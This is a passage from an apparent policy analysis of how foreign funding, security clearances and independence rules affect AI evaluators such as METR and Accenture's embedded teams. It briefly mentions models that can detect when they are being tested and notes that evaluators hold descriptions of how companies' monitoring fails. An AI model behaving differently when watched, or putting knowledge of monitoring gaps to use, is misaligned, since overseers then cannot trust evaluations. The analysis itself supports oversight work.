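METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to CNBC. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024. The two figures are not directly comparable because commitments can cover several years. METR has not published the foreign share of either.

Growth on this scale can bring an existing foreign grant below the SF 328's 5 percent line for a single source. For example, a $1 million foreign grant would have been 7.4 percent of METR's 2024 contributions. If the $71 million included the same grant each year and arrived evenly over three years, METR would receive about $23.7 million a year, and the grant would be 4.2 percent of that.

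Epoch AI's 2026 grants also suggest that foreign money can be a small part of an evaluator's funding, since they come mostly from the American grantmaker Coefficient Giving. But Epoch AI and METR are among the best-known groups in the field, and a new evaluator with two donors could easily get half its money from abroad.

#### Does the money carry control?

An evaluator can accept foreign money without giving the funder control, because an evaluator that can turn down an AI company's money can also turn down a foreign funder's request for a veto.

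An evaluator that refuses an AI company's money is still open to the company's influence, because the company controls access. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side". METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, faced this problem when they investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI. Reuters reports that they stood by their findings but acknowledged worrying that they might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. That concern affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

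#### Can American donors replace foreign ones?

METR's fundraising suggests that a prominent evaluator could replace a modest foreign grant. METR raised the money in a year when AI safety was constantly in the news, so a less prominent group should not expect the same success.

Independence rules also limit which American donors an evaluator can accept. Many of the wealthy Americans who care most about AI safety are employees or shareholders of AI companies. METR refuses gifts from frontier companies' employees, so it cannot replace a German foundation's money with a donation from an OpenAI engineer, even though DCSA would not object to the engineer.

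The argument is therefore strongest for a small evaluator that depends on a foreign funder with approval rights and has no American donor ready to replace it. It is fairly weak for METR, based on the public evidence. Commercial evaluators can face foreign-influence problems too. Accenture's federal business, for example, has to manage its foreign ownership. Its advantage in classified work comes from its government customers and its ability to pay for compliance.

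### How strict the rules should be

#### The case for strict rules

Evaluators can hold material that foreign intelligence services would want, such as descriptions of how a company's monitoring fails, or models without safeguards. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that someone had asked his company to build a harder cybersecurity test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. He said he would have to buy each flaw for $50,000 to $100,000, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. A test with 40 flaws would cost $2 million to $4 million to build, so it would be well worth stealing.

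Reviewing donors does little to stop theft. The attackers who stole a METR key in March did not need a seat on its board. Good computer security and careful hiring would protect against most such attacks, and a developer can require both by contract. A foreign-influence review is more useful against a funder that could place its own person on the staff or insist on seeing the results. This danger is narrower but serious enough to justify a review when the material is classified.

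Evaluators may also learn the secrets of several companies at once, so a spy on one team could learn about more than one company. METR has staff inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Accenture plans to work for other developers in the same way, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

AI companies also worry that evaluators could carry their secrets to rivals. Reuters reports that the measures discussed in October included having company employees watch the embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. METR later reached agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so any such bar presumably applies to individual evaluators.

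A facility clearance would do little about this commercial risk. An American researcher with no foreign ties could pass one American company's methods to another, and a foreign-influence review would not have predicted this. Separate teams address the problem more directly, but they are hard for small groups to maintain. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so the six at Anthropic are already more than a tenth of that total. Having company employees watch the team could also make other employees reluctant to speak frankly.

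#### The case against strict rules

Strict rules may exclude people whose skills are scarce. Some outside testers told Axios in July that they were getting days to study a model before its release, down from weeks. Excluding non-citizens and groups with foreign funding would leave even fewer people to do the work. An agency might then have nobody who knows how to test a model that can detect when it is being tested.

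Defenders of the rules can answer that most AI evaluation is unclassified and remains open to non-citizens. For classified work, an agency can borrow a US citizen from a nonprofit without clearing the nonprofit. This answer is good as long as classified tests remain a small share of the total. It would be much weaker if the government moved most testing of advanced models into classified settings, because non-citizens could then do little except write tests for others to run.

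Strict rules may also favor large contractors. Accenture Federal Services has a security team almost half the size of METR's whole staff. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned that a handful of organizations should not control oversight, according to AFP. If only large contractors can afford to qualify, the government may come to rely on firms that also sell services to the AI companies.

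A small organization can still get a clearance, as the five-person facility in GAO's interviews did. The government could sponsor small evaluators for specific tests and pay for their security staff, which would reduce the contractors' advantage without relaxing the rules on who may see classified information.
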